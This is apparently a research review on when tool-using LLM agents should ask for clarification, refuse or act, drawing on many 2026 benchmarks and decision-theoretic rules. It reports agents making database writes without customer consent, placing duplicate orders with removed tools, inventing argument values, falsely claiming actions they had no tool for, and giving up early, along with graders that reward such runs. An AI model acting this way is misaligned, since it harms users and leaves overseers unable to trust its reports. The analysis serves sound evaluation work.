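The rule assumes that the agent's p is accurate, that every wrong call does the same harm, and that the user knows the answer and gives it. It also ignores any harm from delay and assumes that one answer settles everything. If an answer only raises the probability of being right from p to q, the question is worth asking when (q − p) × L > c. With the values of L and c above, the probability must rise by more than 0.05, so a question that raises it from 0.93 to 0.97 isn't worth asking.

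*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) works through a similar case, in which a robot has failed at a task and must choose a repair. The right repair carries a penalty of 1, a wrong one 10, and a question 3. If the robot diagnoses the fault correctly 40% of the time, its expected penalty is 7.0 for acting and 5.4 for asking, so it should ask. At 80% the figures are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act. (If the answer always identified the right repair, the expected penalty for asking would be 4, so the calculation evidently allows for some wrong repairs even after a question.) The robot should act when its accuracy is above 0.59. This threshold rises to 0.82 if the penalty for a question is 1 and falls to 0.24 if it is 6. The accuracy that matters is the robot's own, even if a better system could diagnose the fault.

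No single threshold will suit every tool. According to *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a fixed probability threshold is guaranteed to be the best policy only if the benefit of acting rises with that probability and the other features of the action stay fixed. An airline's agent would need a stricter threshold for cancelling a non-refundable ticket than for making a free change.

Often the agent can also search before asking anyone. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that can keep searching or submit a question to a person who is not always available. In its worked example, the agent should ask at once if the fee for asking is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if the fee is 3, after three if it is 8, and after six if it is 60.

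### How unjustified calls pass the test

In September 2026, Zhao and colleagues examined whether models make the right kind of move at all. They ran 26 models on the multi-turn part of BFCL and sorted each output into one of four action classes: calling a tool, asking, refusing or confirming. Outputs that fitted none of these went into a residual class. They then compared two figures for each model in each category of task:

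- **Gold Action Recall** is the share of conversations in which the model makes the required kind of move on at least one turn.
- **Accuracy** is the share of conversations that BFCL's state grader passes.

If a model had to make the right kind of move to pass, accuracy could never be higher than recall. When accuracy is higher, the grader has passed conversations in which the model never made the right kind of move. When recall is much higher than accuracy, the model often made the right kind of move but then failed for another reason, such as choosing the wrong tool or losing track of the state.

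Unjustified calls can pass because the grader skips the turn that lacks information. In one conversation, an agent filled a missing argument with the made-up value `my_token`. The script supplied the real value on the next turn, the agent recovered, and the final state matched the reference.

The table gives results, in per cent, for eight of the models. The xLAM and Hammer models are open and specialised for tool calling, Qwen3-8B and GLM 5.1 are open and general-purpose, and the last three are closed.

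| Model | Overall accuracy | Asked when a parameter was missing | Passed those tasks | Refused when a function was missing | Passed those tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xLAM-2-8b | 71.8 | 19.5 | 65.5 | 10.0 | 73.5 |
| xLAM-2-70b | 77.5 | 8.5 | 74.5 | 17.0 | 76.5 |
| Hammer-2.1-7B | 24.0 | 0.5 | 22.0 | 0.0 | 27.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.4 | 84.0 | 36.0 | 40.0 | 41.0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 69.4 | 85.5 | 62.5 | 37.0 | 69.5 |
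| gpt-5.4 | 51.6 | 44.0 | 41.5 | 65.5 | 52.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.1 | 85.0 | 39.5 | 66.5 | 45.5 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 55.9 | 24.0 | 38.5 | 22.0 | 51.5 |

When a parameter was missing, xLAM-2-8b asked a question in only 19.5% of conversations but passed 65.5%, so at least 46% passed without a question. Qwen3-8B, a model of the same size, asked in 84% and passed only 36%. Anyone choosing between the two by overall accuracy would pick xLAM-2-8b, even though it rarely asks.

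A model can ask when it should and still be accurate. GLM 5.1 nearly matched xLAM-2-8b overall and asked in 85.5% of the conversations where it should have. Doubao-Seed-1.8 behaved much like the specialised models, so the difference is not simply between open and closed models. Within the Qwen3 family, recall on missing parameters varied by only 5.5 points from the 4B to the 32B models, while accuracy on the same tasks rose by 14.5 points.

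Most models were worse at refusing than at asking. When a user told Qwen3-8B to "fill up my car" without giving an amount, it asked how many litres. When the function for filling the tank was missing, the model skipped that part of the request without comment and started the engine.

Wrong tools and wrong arguments still cause many failures. In the two categories where calling a tool was correct, every model made a call in at least 77% of conversations, but accuracy was much lower. Granite-3.2-8B made a call in 96% of the base conversations but passed only 9% of them. High recall in these categories is also weak evidence that a model can judge when to call a tool, because a model that called one on every turn would have 100% recall.

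### A duplicate order and unconfirmed writes

One of the stock-trading conversations shows how a correctly formed call can do harm. The user wanted to buy Tesla shares, but the designers had removed `place_order` for that turn. xLAM-2-8b checked the account and the share price, then called `place_order` anyway, with every argument correct. The designers restored the function on the next turn, and the model called it again. The account then held two orders, so the simulator had evidently carried out the first. In an audit by Zhao and colleagues, 72 of 78 xLAM-2-8b conversations with a missing function included a call to that function. A live system might well reject a call to a tool it no longer offers, so the more realistic danger is that an agent calls a working tool before it should.

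The written policy in τ²-bench requires the agent to get the customer's explicit consent before every write to the database, but the benchmark's score does not measure whether it did. Zhao and colleagues had gpt-5.4 read the conversation before each write and decide whether the customer had agreed. In the airline tasks, Qwen3-14B obtained consent for 28.8% of its writes, yet 36.4% of its writes occurred in runs that passed. In the retail tasks, the figures were 34.2% and 50.5%. Some passing runs must therefore have included writes the customer had not approved. The closed models obtained consent for between 89.2% and 100% of their writes, although gpt-5.4 was also judging its own conversations.

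xLAM-2-8b never made a write in these tests. It still passed 46% of the airline tasks, because in some of them the correct outcome is an unchanged database. A state grader can therefore reward an agent for being unable to act, just as it can reward one for acting too soon.

### What happens when software blocks the call

To see whether they could change a model's choice of move without retraining it, Zhao and colleagues intervened in the conversations of six models. Their software flagged a call as suspect if it used a function missing from the model's starting list, or a value that nobody had given the model. It then did one of two things:

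- **Retry.** The software withdrew the first flagged call in the conversation and asked the model to respond again without calling a tool.
- **Bypass.** The software acted only on the turn that lacked information, where it replaced the flagged call with a fixed statement that the agent could not proceed yet.

Retry made the models refuse more often. With a missing function, ToolACE-2-8B's recall rose from 12.5% to 48.5%. But accuracy fell in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and category, and gpt-5.4 lost 30 points on missing parameters. The main problem was that retries often came on the wrong turn. For the five open models, 11% to 49% of retries came on the turn that required a question or refusal, and the rest interrupted turns that required a tool call.

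Bypass raised accuracy in 11 of the 12 combinations and lowered it in none. With a missing function, xLAM-2-8b improved from 73.5% to 82.0%. Bypass changed only the suspect call, so this is good evidence that some premature calls damage the rest of the conversation. Deployed systems can't use Bypass because it relies on BFCL's marker of the turn that lacks information, which they don't have.

### What the labels miss

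The study's software recognised tool calls by their syntax, and questions, refusals and confirmations by key phrases anywhere in the output. Key phrases don't show whether the agent asked for the missing value. An output that both called a tool and asked a question counted as a call, but counting it as a question instead raised recall by at most 4.5 points in the four models checked.

Counting a question on any turn is also lenient, since a model gets credit even if it asks on the wrong one. When Zhao and colleagues counted only the turns that lacked information, Qwen3-8B's recall on missing parameters fell from 84.0% to 66.0%, and xLAM-2-8b's fell from 19.5% to 15.5%. Qwen3-8B still scored much higher, but the leniency may matter more on τ²-bench. xLAM-2-8b scored 100% there for asking in the tasks that required a question, but passed only 3.6% of those in the retail domain. The perfect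 score may mean little, because a customer-service conversation almost always contains some question, such as a request for an order number.

Comparing recall with accuracy can also understate the masking. Gpt-5.4 asked in 44.0% of the missing-parameter conversations and passed 41.5%, so its accuracy does not exceed its recall, but it may still have passed some conversations without asking. The audit could catch some of these problems, but both raters were copies of Claude Opus 4.7, so their close agreement is less reassuring than agreement between two people would be.

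A paired test avoids several of these weaknesses. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 263 pairs of tasks in which the agent should act in one version and hold back in the other. The versions differ in a single detail of the instruction, the environment or the tools. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. When a task involves a write, the scorer checks the log for the write as well as the agent's final message. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of 17 models, at 59.5%, and 13 scored below 50%.

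Some agents in these tests carried out part of a request before checking whether they could complete the rest. When asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure, they cancelled first, found no suitable seat, and told the user that the rebooking had failed. The user had asked for the cancellation and the agents called the correct tool, but they should have used a read call to check for seats first.

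### How much questions help

*Beyond Correctness* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2026) measured how asking more questions affects an agent's accuracy. Claude Opus 4.8 had to turn underspecified requests into database queries, and another instance of the same model played the user. When the agent was told to ask two questions before submitting, 64.9% of its queries returned the correct result, compared with 88.9% when it was told to ask ten. The test set contained only the 171 of 300 original tasks that the agent could solve when given all the clarifications in advance, so both figures would probably be lower on an unfiltered set.

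The later questions were much less useful. With a budget of ten questions, the agent asked on average 4.8 about ambiguities listed in the benchmark's annotations, 2.9 about details that weren't critical, and 1.8 that the user could not answer. The eight extra questions raised accuracy by 24 points, or about 3 points each. By the rule for questions that settle only part of the matter, these extra questions were worth asking on average only if a wrong query is more than about 33 times as bad as asking a question.

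When left to decide for itself, the agent asked 2.3 questions per task and got 74.3% right. In 40.4% of all tasks it produced the correct result without asking about every ambiguity, so here too a correct outcome often rested on an unchecked guess. Besides missing some gaps, the agent failed to ask about others it had noticed. When told to list its questions first, it planned 4.1 on average but asked 3.3. It often went straight to the query after a few answers and never mentioned the remaining questions again.

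Asking more questions can also make results worse. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026), a strategy built around clarification reduced wrong assumptions on the AmbigQA question set from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation. But accuracy fell from 63.47% to 59.80%, and the conversations became more than twice as long. Many of the added questions were repetitive or irrelevant.

How often an agent asks for clarification depends partly on its harness, the software around the model. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) paired five models with four harnesses on 48 tasks, for 20,160 runs in total. Each task had a complete version and six versions in which the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. Averaged over the models, agents asked for clarification in 26.6% of the underspecified runs with the NullClaw harness, and in 8.5% to 10.7% with each of the other three. Rates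 varied more between harnesses than between models, mostly because of NullClaw. A harness that suits one model may not suit another. Moving from OpenClaw to NullClaw raised the success rate of DeepSeek's larger model by 8.6 points and lowered that of GPT-5.6 Sol by 8.1.

The kind of information that was missing made a large difference (all figures are percentages):

| Version of the task | Finished the work | Kept to the constraints | Did both | Did both, estimated with answers |
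|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 36.6 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 29.1 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

An agent without a goal usually gets stuck, which gives it a reason to ask. If only the constraints are missing, it can still finish, and it does so as often as with complete instructions. It seldom asks what it is forbidden to do. The score of zero is harsh because the evaluators held the agents to rules that the request no longer stated, but real users also leave out rules they take for granted.

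The last column is an estimate, because nobody answered the agents' questions. For every run that included a question, Huang and colleagues substituted the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. This assumes that one question would have supplied all the missing information. Even on that generous assumption, success without constraints would rise only to 3.2%, because so few agents asked.

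### Asking the user or looking it up

Sometimes the agent can find the missing fact without asking the user. *CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) tests this with a simulated voice assistant for cars, which has 58 tools and 19 rules to follow. Suppose the driver wants to go to Paris and there are three routes. The agent should check the driver's stored preferences and follow any that applies, such as always taking the fastest route, and ask the driver only if none does.

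The instructions tell the agent to check the car's own data before asking the driver. The agent fails the task if it asks a needless question or wrongly changes a setting, even if it later corrects the setting, because an unexpected change might distract the driver. This scoring catches premature changes that a check of the final state would miss.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 46% of the 50 ambiguous tasks in all three of its attempts. GPT-5 solved 68% at least once but only 36% in all three, so it could often find the right approach but did not do so reliably. The specialised model xLAM-2-32b solved 12% in all three.

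Kirmayr and colleagues then read through GPT-5's failures on tasks where its results were poor or inconsistent. They attributed about 90% of its failures on the ambiguous tasks to premature actions, which included acting on a best guess and questioning the driver before checking the car's data. GPT-5 still acted prematurely with its reasoning mode, although it made fewer errors of logic and execution on ordinary tasks than GPT-4.1, which has no such mode. Mistakes by the simulated driver were the sole cause of failure in only four of the 50 tasks.

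The benchmark also includes 90 tasks that the agent cannot complete, because the designers removed a tool, a parameter or part of a result. The agent should say so. GPT-5 did this in all three attempts on 60% of the tasks, the highest score of any model. GPT-4.1 often claimed to have carried out an action for which it had no tool.

### Why agents call anyway

Agents often proceed even when the model can recognise that a request is incomplete. According to *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), language models can often identify an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but they rarely ask for clarification when responding to one. Giving them retrieved documents makes them even less likely to ask, whether or not the question is ambiguous. Li and colleagues found similarly that when an agent received all the information in a database at the start, it asked fewer questions and its accuracy fell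 from 74.3% to 69.6%.

Research agents also tend to proceed when a question is missing details. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, removed details from research questions and gave the incomplete questions to three agents that search the web and write reports. Most often the agents gave no sign of noticing that anything was missing. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and continued. Reports with a stated assumption lost more quality than the others in three of the four conditions, perhaps because the agents noticed only the most serious gaps.

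Training is a plausible cause of these errors. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models rarely refuse because their training rewards them for producing calls, and Kirmayr and colleagues likewise blame training that favours plausible completions over admitting failure. Neither group tested its explanation. The low recall of the specialised models is consistent with both, but these models differ from the general-purpose ones in more than their training on tool calls. Kirmayr and colleagues note, for example, that xLAM-2-32b is built on Qwen2.5, whereas the general-purpose models in the BFCL comparison include Qwen3. A fair test would compare one base model before and after training on tool calls, but no such comparison exists for missing parameters.

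In experiments on a related problem in mathematics, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, studied models that call tools for problems they can solve unaided. When training rewarded only a correct final answer, the number of rounds of tool calls grew during training, eventually by 65%. A reward that also counted efficiency cut tool calls by 66.7% in a 7-billion-parameter model and by 60.7% in a 32-billion-parameter model, without lowering accuracy. The choice of reward can therefore cause unnecessary calls. The same mechanism may make an airline's agent invent a date, but this is only an inference, because a needless calculation differs from a write call with a missing argument.

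Making more tool calls is not always a fault. In *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), reinforcement learning raised the average number of calls per attempt at an arithmetic game from below one to about one, and accuracy also improved.

In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (October 2026), Gong, Han and colleagues looked inside the model for the decision to call a tool. They worked mainly with Qwen3-8B, which begins every tool call with a special marker, so its first token shows whether it is making a call. They wrote pairs of coding requests that differed in one verb. The model called a tool when asked to "write" a function and answered in text when asked to "discuss" it.

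They then recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, at its 24th layer. For each of 300 pairs, they subtracted the activations for the "discuss" request from those for the "write" request. They averaged these differences into a single list of numbers, which they named the tool-call vector. On 200 new pairs, adding the vector made the model call a tool for every request it would otherwise have answered in text, and subtracting it stopped every call.

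The vector also worked in the middle of τ²-bench conversations, though less completely. Subtracting it suppressed 36.7% of the calls, and adding it produced a call on 70% of the turns where the model would have replied in text. A random vector of the same size had almost no effect. Gong and colleagues found similar vectors in six other models. These results together are strong evidence that an internal signal controls whether these models call a tool.

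They also traced where the signal comes from. The instructions that come with a set of tools include a template for formatting calls, which creates a strong tendency to call. With the full instructions, the probability of a call was about 0.85 for a neutral coding request and 0.004 for a request to discuss or explore. Without the template, it was close to zero for both. Verbs such as "discuss" activate features in the model that counteract this tendency, while verbs such as "write" have little effect on it. When the experimenters switched off the five strongest of these features, the model called tools for 25.5% of the requests it had previously answered in text.

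For these models and prompts, then, calling a tool is close to the default once there is a task to do, unless something in the request suppresses the call. Agents may call tools prematurely because a missing date does not trigger that suppression. Gong and colleagues did not test this explanation. Their requests were not missing any parameters, and they checked only whether the model made a call, not whether it chose a suitable tool or supplied valid arguments. A direct test would repeat the experiment with pairs of requests that differ only in whether the user has given the date.

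## Plans that rest on guesses about the hidden environment

An agent that calls tools by default will sometimes rely on facts it has not checked. For example, to move a passenger from a Friday flight to a Sunday one, an airline's agent might plan to call `change_booking`, charge the stored card and email a new itinerary. This plan works only if the ticket allows changes, Sunday's flight has a seat and the card is still valid. The agent can check each fact before relying on it, or assume all three and repair the plan if something goes wrong.

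An agent's planning commitment is how far it plans beyond what it knows. In *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (October 2026), Huang, Cao and colleagues measured the drawbacks of different levels of commitment.

### Conservative and aggressive planning

A conservative agent, in their definition, relies only on facts it was told or has observed. These facts are seldom enough for a complete plan, so it plans towards something nearer than the goal, such as an unexplored room, and extends the plan once it gets there. An aggressive agent fills every gap with an assumed value, plans all the way to the goal, and replans only when the environment rejects an action. The definition is strict enough that an agent counts as committing to a guess if it picks one door over another on a hunch about where it leads.

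Huang and colleagues built two text-based test environments. In one of them, Coin Collector, the agent is in a house of nine rooms. It knows which room it is in and which one holds a coin, but not how the rooms connect. The 100 floor plans share certain patterns, and in one condition the aggressive agents received ten background statistics about them, called priors. For example, one prior was that room 2 lies directly east of room 1 in 86% of cases.

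The second environment is a simplified version of ALFWorld, a widely used household simulation. It has five rooms, 15 pieces of furniture or containers, and 15 objects. In a typical task, the agent must put a pair of slippers in the hall cabinet without knowing where the slippers or the cabinet are, or how the rooms connect. The agents received no statistics here, but the objects are in realistic places, so the agents can use common sense as a prior.

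Each strategy came in two forms. As a planner, the model writes the actions itself. As a formalizer, it describes the world in PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, and conventional planning software works out the actions.

The table shows Coin Collector results averaged across DeepSeek-Flash, Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B when all connections were hidden. A failed attempt usually means the environment rejected an action.

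| Agent | Problems solved (%) | Failed attempts per problem | Model calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative planner | 100.0 | 0.04 | 4.37 |
| Aggressive planner, no priors | 99.3 | 2.80 | 3.79 |
| Aggressive planner, with priors | 100.0 | 1.53 | 2.53 |
| Conservative formalizer | 91.7 | 0.73 | 5.14 |
| Aggressive formalizer, no priors | 91.3 | 2.96 | 4.19 |
| Aggressive formalizer, with priors | 89.7 | 2.08 | 3.27 |

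The conservative and aggressive strategies solved about the same share of problems. The formalizers' lower scores come from Qwen, which had trouble writing valid PDDL under either strategy. Conservative planners almost never failed an attempt, while aggressive planners without priors failed nearly three times per problem and made only 13% fewer model calls. With priors, aggressive agents made about 40% fewer calls than conservative ones, though they still failed more often.

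The 40% figure combines the effect of the aggressive strategy with the effect of the priors, which the conservative agents never received. Huang and colleagues withheld them because they considered using a statistic to choose a door a form of commitment. For the planners, about two thirds of the saving appeared only when the aggressive agents got the priors. An agent that used the statistics only to decide where to look first might have kept much of the saving with few of the failures, but the experiment did not include one.

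Whether aggressive planning is worthwhile depends on how much harm a failed action does. With priors, an aggressive planner saved 1.84 model calls per problem but had 1.49 more failures than a conservative one, so it comes out ahead only if a failure is less harmful than about 1.2 extra calls. Without priors, it saved 0.58 calls and had 2.76 more failures, which lowers that threshold to about 0.2 calls. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend aggressive planning when good priors exist and mistakes are easy to undo, as when an agent clicks through a familiar website, and conservative planning for work such as running a laboratory protocol.

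Long plans are especially vulnerable to wrong guesses. If a route depends on three independent guesses about connections, each 83% likely to be right, the whole route is right only 57% of the time. In the experiment, aggressive planners without priors failed 1.93 times per problem when the coin was two moves away and 4.24 times when it was five or six moves away. Conservative planners hardly ever failed at any distance, but their calls rose from 3.14 to 6.62 as the distance grew.

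The planners' results on ALFWorld were similar. Qwen's conservative planner needed 5.89 calls and failed 0.14 times per problem, while its aggressive planner needed 3.67 calls and failed 2.67 times. Among the formalizers, however, the aggressive versions failed less often than the conservative ones. None of the four formalizers solved more than 75% of the full set of problems, and two solved 30% or less, so their results probably reflect the difficulty of describing the household in PDDL more than the effect of commitment.

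Huang and colleagues also tried mixed strategies on Coin Collector. With priors, planners that switched from aggressive to conservative after a set number of failures averaged 1.05 failures and 2.87 calls, a reasonable compromise. Planners that chose their own strategy behaved much like aggressive planners when they had priors, with 1.39 failures per problem. Without priors they failed 1.47 times, about half as often as planners told to be aggressive, so the models are somewhat more cautious when they know less.

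### Priors treated almost as facts

A formalizer has to write down its assumptions, which makes them easy to inspect. Huang and colleagues compared the PDDL files with what the agents had observed and found that the models relied heavily on the priors and wrote many of them into the files as facts.

Some of this is due to the format. Ordinary PDDL has no simple way to record that a connection exists with 86% probability, so the model must either include it or leave it out. The models also did not ignore the percentages, since they used high-probability connections much more than low-probability ones. But Gemini-3-Flash sometimes asserted a likely connection after seeing that it was absent. Its failures from contradicting known facts rose from 0.47 per problem without priors to 0.79 with them. These contradictions aren't due to the format, since the model could have left the connection out.

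The priors in this experiment were as accurate as possible because Huang and colleagues calculated them from the same 100 floor plans that they used for testing. These priors reduced the formalizers' failures from wrong assumptions by 42% to 46%. The experiment did not test inaccurate priors, but the models relied too heavily on accurate ones, which suggests that inaccurate ones would do harm. A company's priors are likely to be less accurate. For example, an airline's agent might have instructions saying that most tickets of a certain type allow changes, written before the fare rules were tightened. If the agent behaved like Gemini-3-Flash, it might follow those instructions even after `get_booking` had returned a record that contradicted them.

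### Hidden state, noise and change in one game

An agent may guess wrong about its environment because it lacks facts, because it misread what it saw, or because the environment has changed since it looked. In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (February 2026), Pezeshkpour and Hruschka built a game in which they could adjust these problems separately.

The agent moves around a square grid, collects three keys and leaves through a door. It sees only the 5 × 5 block of cells around it. Some cells stay unknown until it spends energy to measure them, and certain tiles have effects that the instructions don't reveal. The game can also misreport cells, make moves fail, spread hazards to neighbouring cells, and teleport the agent.

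With all these difficulties switched on, the best win rates were 50% on a 6 × 6 grid (Gemini 3 Pro), 42% on 8 × 8 (Gemini 3 Flash) and 38% on 10 × 10 (Gemini 3 Pro). Qwen3, which ran without a reasoning mode, won one game in 150. The other four models mostly scanned and measured before moving, whereas Qwen3 hardly looked around first and spent many of its early steps triggering unfamiliar tiles. This resembles making tool calls prematurely, although Qwen3 might have lost anyway because it is a weaker model.

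Pezeshkpour and Hruschka then switched everything off and varied one factor at a time:

- **Hidden cells.** GPT-5.2's win rate fell sharply when a small or moderate share of cells was hidden. Gemini 3 Pro coped well. GPT-5 mini did badly with few hidden cells and much better with the most, when it also began to measure them, on average 2.6 times per game.
- **Noise.** Moderate noise went along with higher win rates for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, while Gemini 3 Flash got worse as noise increased.
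- **Change.** Spreading hazards generally lowered win rates. Teleporting every ten steps made GPT-5.2 almost unbeatable, perhaps because it revealed more of the map, but less frequent teleports could hurt it.

These results don't support a ranking of the three. Each data point comes from only five games, so a single game moves the win rate by 20 percentage points. An agent that wins 60% of its games in the long run would win all five or at most one in about one of every six sets. Some of the odd patterns, such as noise that appears to help, may well be due to chance. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also fitted a statistical model to predict wins and losses from the game's settings, and it was right only about 60% of the time.

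The GPT-5 mini result is still interesting because it has a plausible explanation. An agent may look things up when a lot is obviously missing, but not when only a little is. If so, an environment with one hidden problem could be more dangerous than one with many visible gaps.

### From games to business tools

In these games, an agent usually finds out quickly that it guessed wrong. Moves in Coin Collector go by compass direction, so an agent can walk through a real door and end up in a different room than it planned. This happened to the aggressive agents in 809 of 3,953 planning rounds. In all but four of the 809, the simulator rejected a later action in the same plan, and the agent learned that its map was wrong. A rejected move also leaves the game unchanged.

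A booking system or a shop may accept a call based on a false assumption and report success, leaving the customer to discover the mistake. A wrong guess in a write call can therefore do more harm than a failed action in Coin Collector. Business agents can also often check a fact with one quick, exact read call or ask the user, an option the agents in these games did not have. Checking before acting should therefore be more worthwhile with business tools than in the games, although the savings and failure rates will differ.

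Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexMCP*, a paper from May 2026, tested agents on software that behaves more like this. Their benchmark has more than 300 tools, about half of which belong to seven simulated applications for messaging, shopping, flights, share trading, weather, news and the operating system. The applications keep their state between calls and start with varied contents, such as old messages and unfinished orders. Each of the 47 tasks has one correct final state, which the grader compares with the agent's result:

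- T is the number of items in the environment that have to change.
- M is the number of those that the agent changed correctly.
- M_b is the number of items that it changed but should have left alone.

The completion rate is M ÷ T and the misbehaving rate is M_b ÷ T. An agent passes only if the first is 1 and the second is 0. Three volunteers with experience of language-model agents did the same tasks with the same tools, by typing the calls into a terminal. All figures are percentages:

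| | Tasks passed | Completion rate | Misbehaving rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.3 | 85.8 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 44.7 | 81.2 | 7.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39.7 | 76.5 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 19.1 | 24.6 | 1.4 |
| Human volunteers | 93.6 | 97.7 | 0.8 |

Gemini 3 Flash made most of the required changes but failed nearly half the tasks, because a single missed item or unwanted change fails a task.

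The most widespread failure Li and colleagues found was assuming that an application starts out empty or in its default state, which they call "clean-slate" bias. In their main example, a user asks an agent to buy something when the shopping cart already contains a banana from an earlier session. The agent adds the new item and checks out the whole cart, so the user pays for a banana they did not ask for. Every call uses a suitable tool, and the user did want a purchase, but the agent checks out before looking in the cart.

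Agents do sometimes check the environment before acting. In another task, Gemini 3 Flash had to buy 10 kg of seedless grapes. After adding them to the cart, it called a tool that lists the cart's contents, saw only the grapes, and then paid. This check would also have revealed any unwanted item in the cart, such as a banana.

A plausible value can mislead an agent more than a missing one. During a long task, Gemini 3 Flash had to book the user a flight to Warsaw. The list of saved passengers contained only one name, Carl Lee, and the agent booked the seat for him, although an earlier tool result had shown that the user's name was Bobby Shaw. In a similar task, Claude Opus 4 found an empty passenger list, looked up the user's name and added it correctly. These cases involve different models and are weak evidence by themselves, but they fit the pattern in the grid game, where GPT-5 mini investigated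 when information was obviously missing.

### Passing errors and crowded tool lists

An agent can also wrongly guess that a task is impossible. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to like a contact's latest post. It found the contact and the post, but its request to like the post returned a network error and a suggestion to try again. GPT-5.1 told the user that it could not complete the action. It had a tool for fixing slow connections, and in the reference solution the agent calls that tool, repeats the request and succeeds.

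Li and colleagues call this habit of giving up early "strategic defeatism" and say it was especially strong in GPT-5.1, which made 2.6 valid calls per task compared with 10.2 for Gemini 3 Flash. Giving up early also kept GPT-5.1 from doing much damage, and its misbehaving rate was the lowest of any model they tested. For an airline, an agent that reports a failed change is better than one that changes the wrong booking, but much worse than one that retries a harmless call. Retrying a write requires some care, because the first attempt may have gone through despite the error.

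As irrelevant tools lengthened the list to more than 300 tools, the success rates of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 fell clearly, while Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4 were largely unaffected. Long tool lists therefore hurt only some models, most of them older.

Hiding tools from the agent made it fail more often. To shorten the prompt, Li and colleagues used a search program to select the 30 tools whose descriptions best matched the request. Gemini 3 Flash's success rate dropped from 55.3% to 13.5%, or to 36.9% when the agent could search for more tools as it worked. This kind of search can miss tools needed for intermediate steps, because a request to like a post, for example, does not resemble the description of a tool that repairs connections. The agent then has to guess what it can do as well as what the environment is like.

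### When the customer controls part of the environment

In the shopping and flight tasks, the agent could have found the missing fact with a read call. The telecom domain of τ²-bench removes that option. The agent works for a phone company and has 13 tools for the company's records. It can use them to enable roaming on a customer's line, for example. The simulated customer has a phone and 30 tools for operating it, for example to check the status bar, restart the phone or turn off aeroplane mode. The agent can't call the customer's tools, so it learns about the phone only from what the customer reports and can change it only by asking the customer to act.

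Barres and colleagues built the tasks by combining small faults, so a customer who can't send picture messages may have several faults to fix. The problem goes away only when all of them are fixed. A grader checks the final state, for instance whether the phone has service. Formally, the setup is a decentralised POMDP, in which two parties each see and control part of the same world.

To separate the difficulty of the repair from the difficulty of working through another person, Barres and colleagues ran three versions of the test:

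- **Default:** the agent guides the customer through the repair.
- **No-User:** the agent receives a written summary of the problem and operates the phone itself.
- **Oracle Plan:** the agent receives the correct sequence of calls, but still has to get the customer to carry out their part.

GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the tasks in the default version, 18 percentage points less than when it worked alone. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 42%, 25 points less than when it worked alone. Both models did better when given the correct plan, and o4-mini improved more, so working out the repair was also part of the difficulty.

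The gap between working alone and working through the customer reflects more than partial observability. An agent working alone can read the phone directly, but it also doesn't have to give clear instructions, and it gets a summary that includes the conditions for success. Some of the loss may come from the simulated customer, who made a mistake in 16% of the conversations that annotators checked, including 6% where the mistake prevented a solution. Success in the default version also fell with the number of actions required, to nearly zero on tasks that needed more than seven. The advantage of working alone shrank from between 30 and 40 points to less than 20 as tasks got longer.

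These figures date from June 2025. Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* now lists several models around 99%, including GLM-5.2 at 99.1%. A model with that score in the default version, where it has to work through the customer, can lose at most about one point by doing so. Shared control therefore doesn't always produce the large gap seen with GPT-4.1 and o4-mini.

The domain is easier than a real support line, however, because the agent's written policy explains how to diagnose each type of fault and the simulated customer uses the phone mainly when the agent asks. Sierra, the company behind the tau-bench tests, reports that leading models now routinely pass 80% of tasks in the retail, airline and telecom domains. In its newer knowledge domain, the agent must find the relevant rules in a large collection of company documents. The leading model there, GPT-5.5, passes only 37.4%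 of tasks. The best score was still only about 40% in an earlier test that gave agents the right documents, so finding them is only part of the difficulty.

### Tools that change between versions

The agent's knowledge of its tools can go out of date as well. In Δτ-Bench, Qiao and colleagues created six successive versions of each collection of tools. Between versions, a tool may get a new name, take different arguments or return its results in another format. One tool may be split into several, or several merged into one. The old tool may disappear or remain available next to its replacement, and some descriptions are deliberately incomplete or out of date. Everything possible in the first version remains possible in the later ones, but it may require different calls.

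The version never changes during a conversation, so this does not test how agents handle information that arrives partway through a task. An agent with no memory of earlier versions only has to work out which of the available tools are suitable. Even so, GLM-5.2, which had a near-perfect telecom score, completed only 32.3% of these tasks. When GPT-5.5 ran in the Codex software, its searches found about 90% of the tools on the most efficient route, but only about a fifth of the tools they returned were on that route.

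Qiao and colleagues then gave another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, progressively more help. The model's success rate rose when it saw only tools from the right domain, and rose further when it saw only the tools that the task used in some version. The rate was highest when every tool was relevant and current. Adding the correct order of calls did not improve it, so the remaining failures were probably not due to poor high-level plans. They may have come from wrong arguments, or from calls made too early, since the simulated user reveals some details only when asked.

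The Δτ-Bench grader checks that the database contains all the required changes but does not penalise extra ones. An agent that changed the right booking and also cancelled another would pass, though it would fail in ComplexMCP. The low success rates may therefore overstate how often the agents did exactly what the user wanted.

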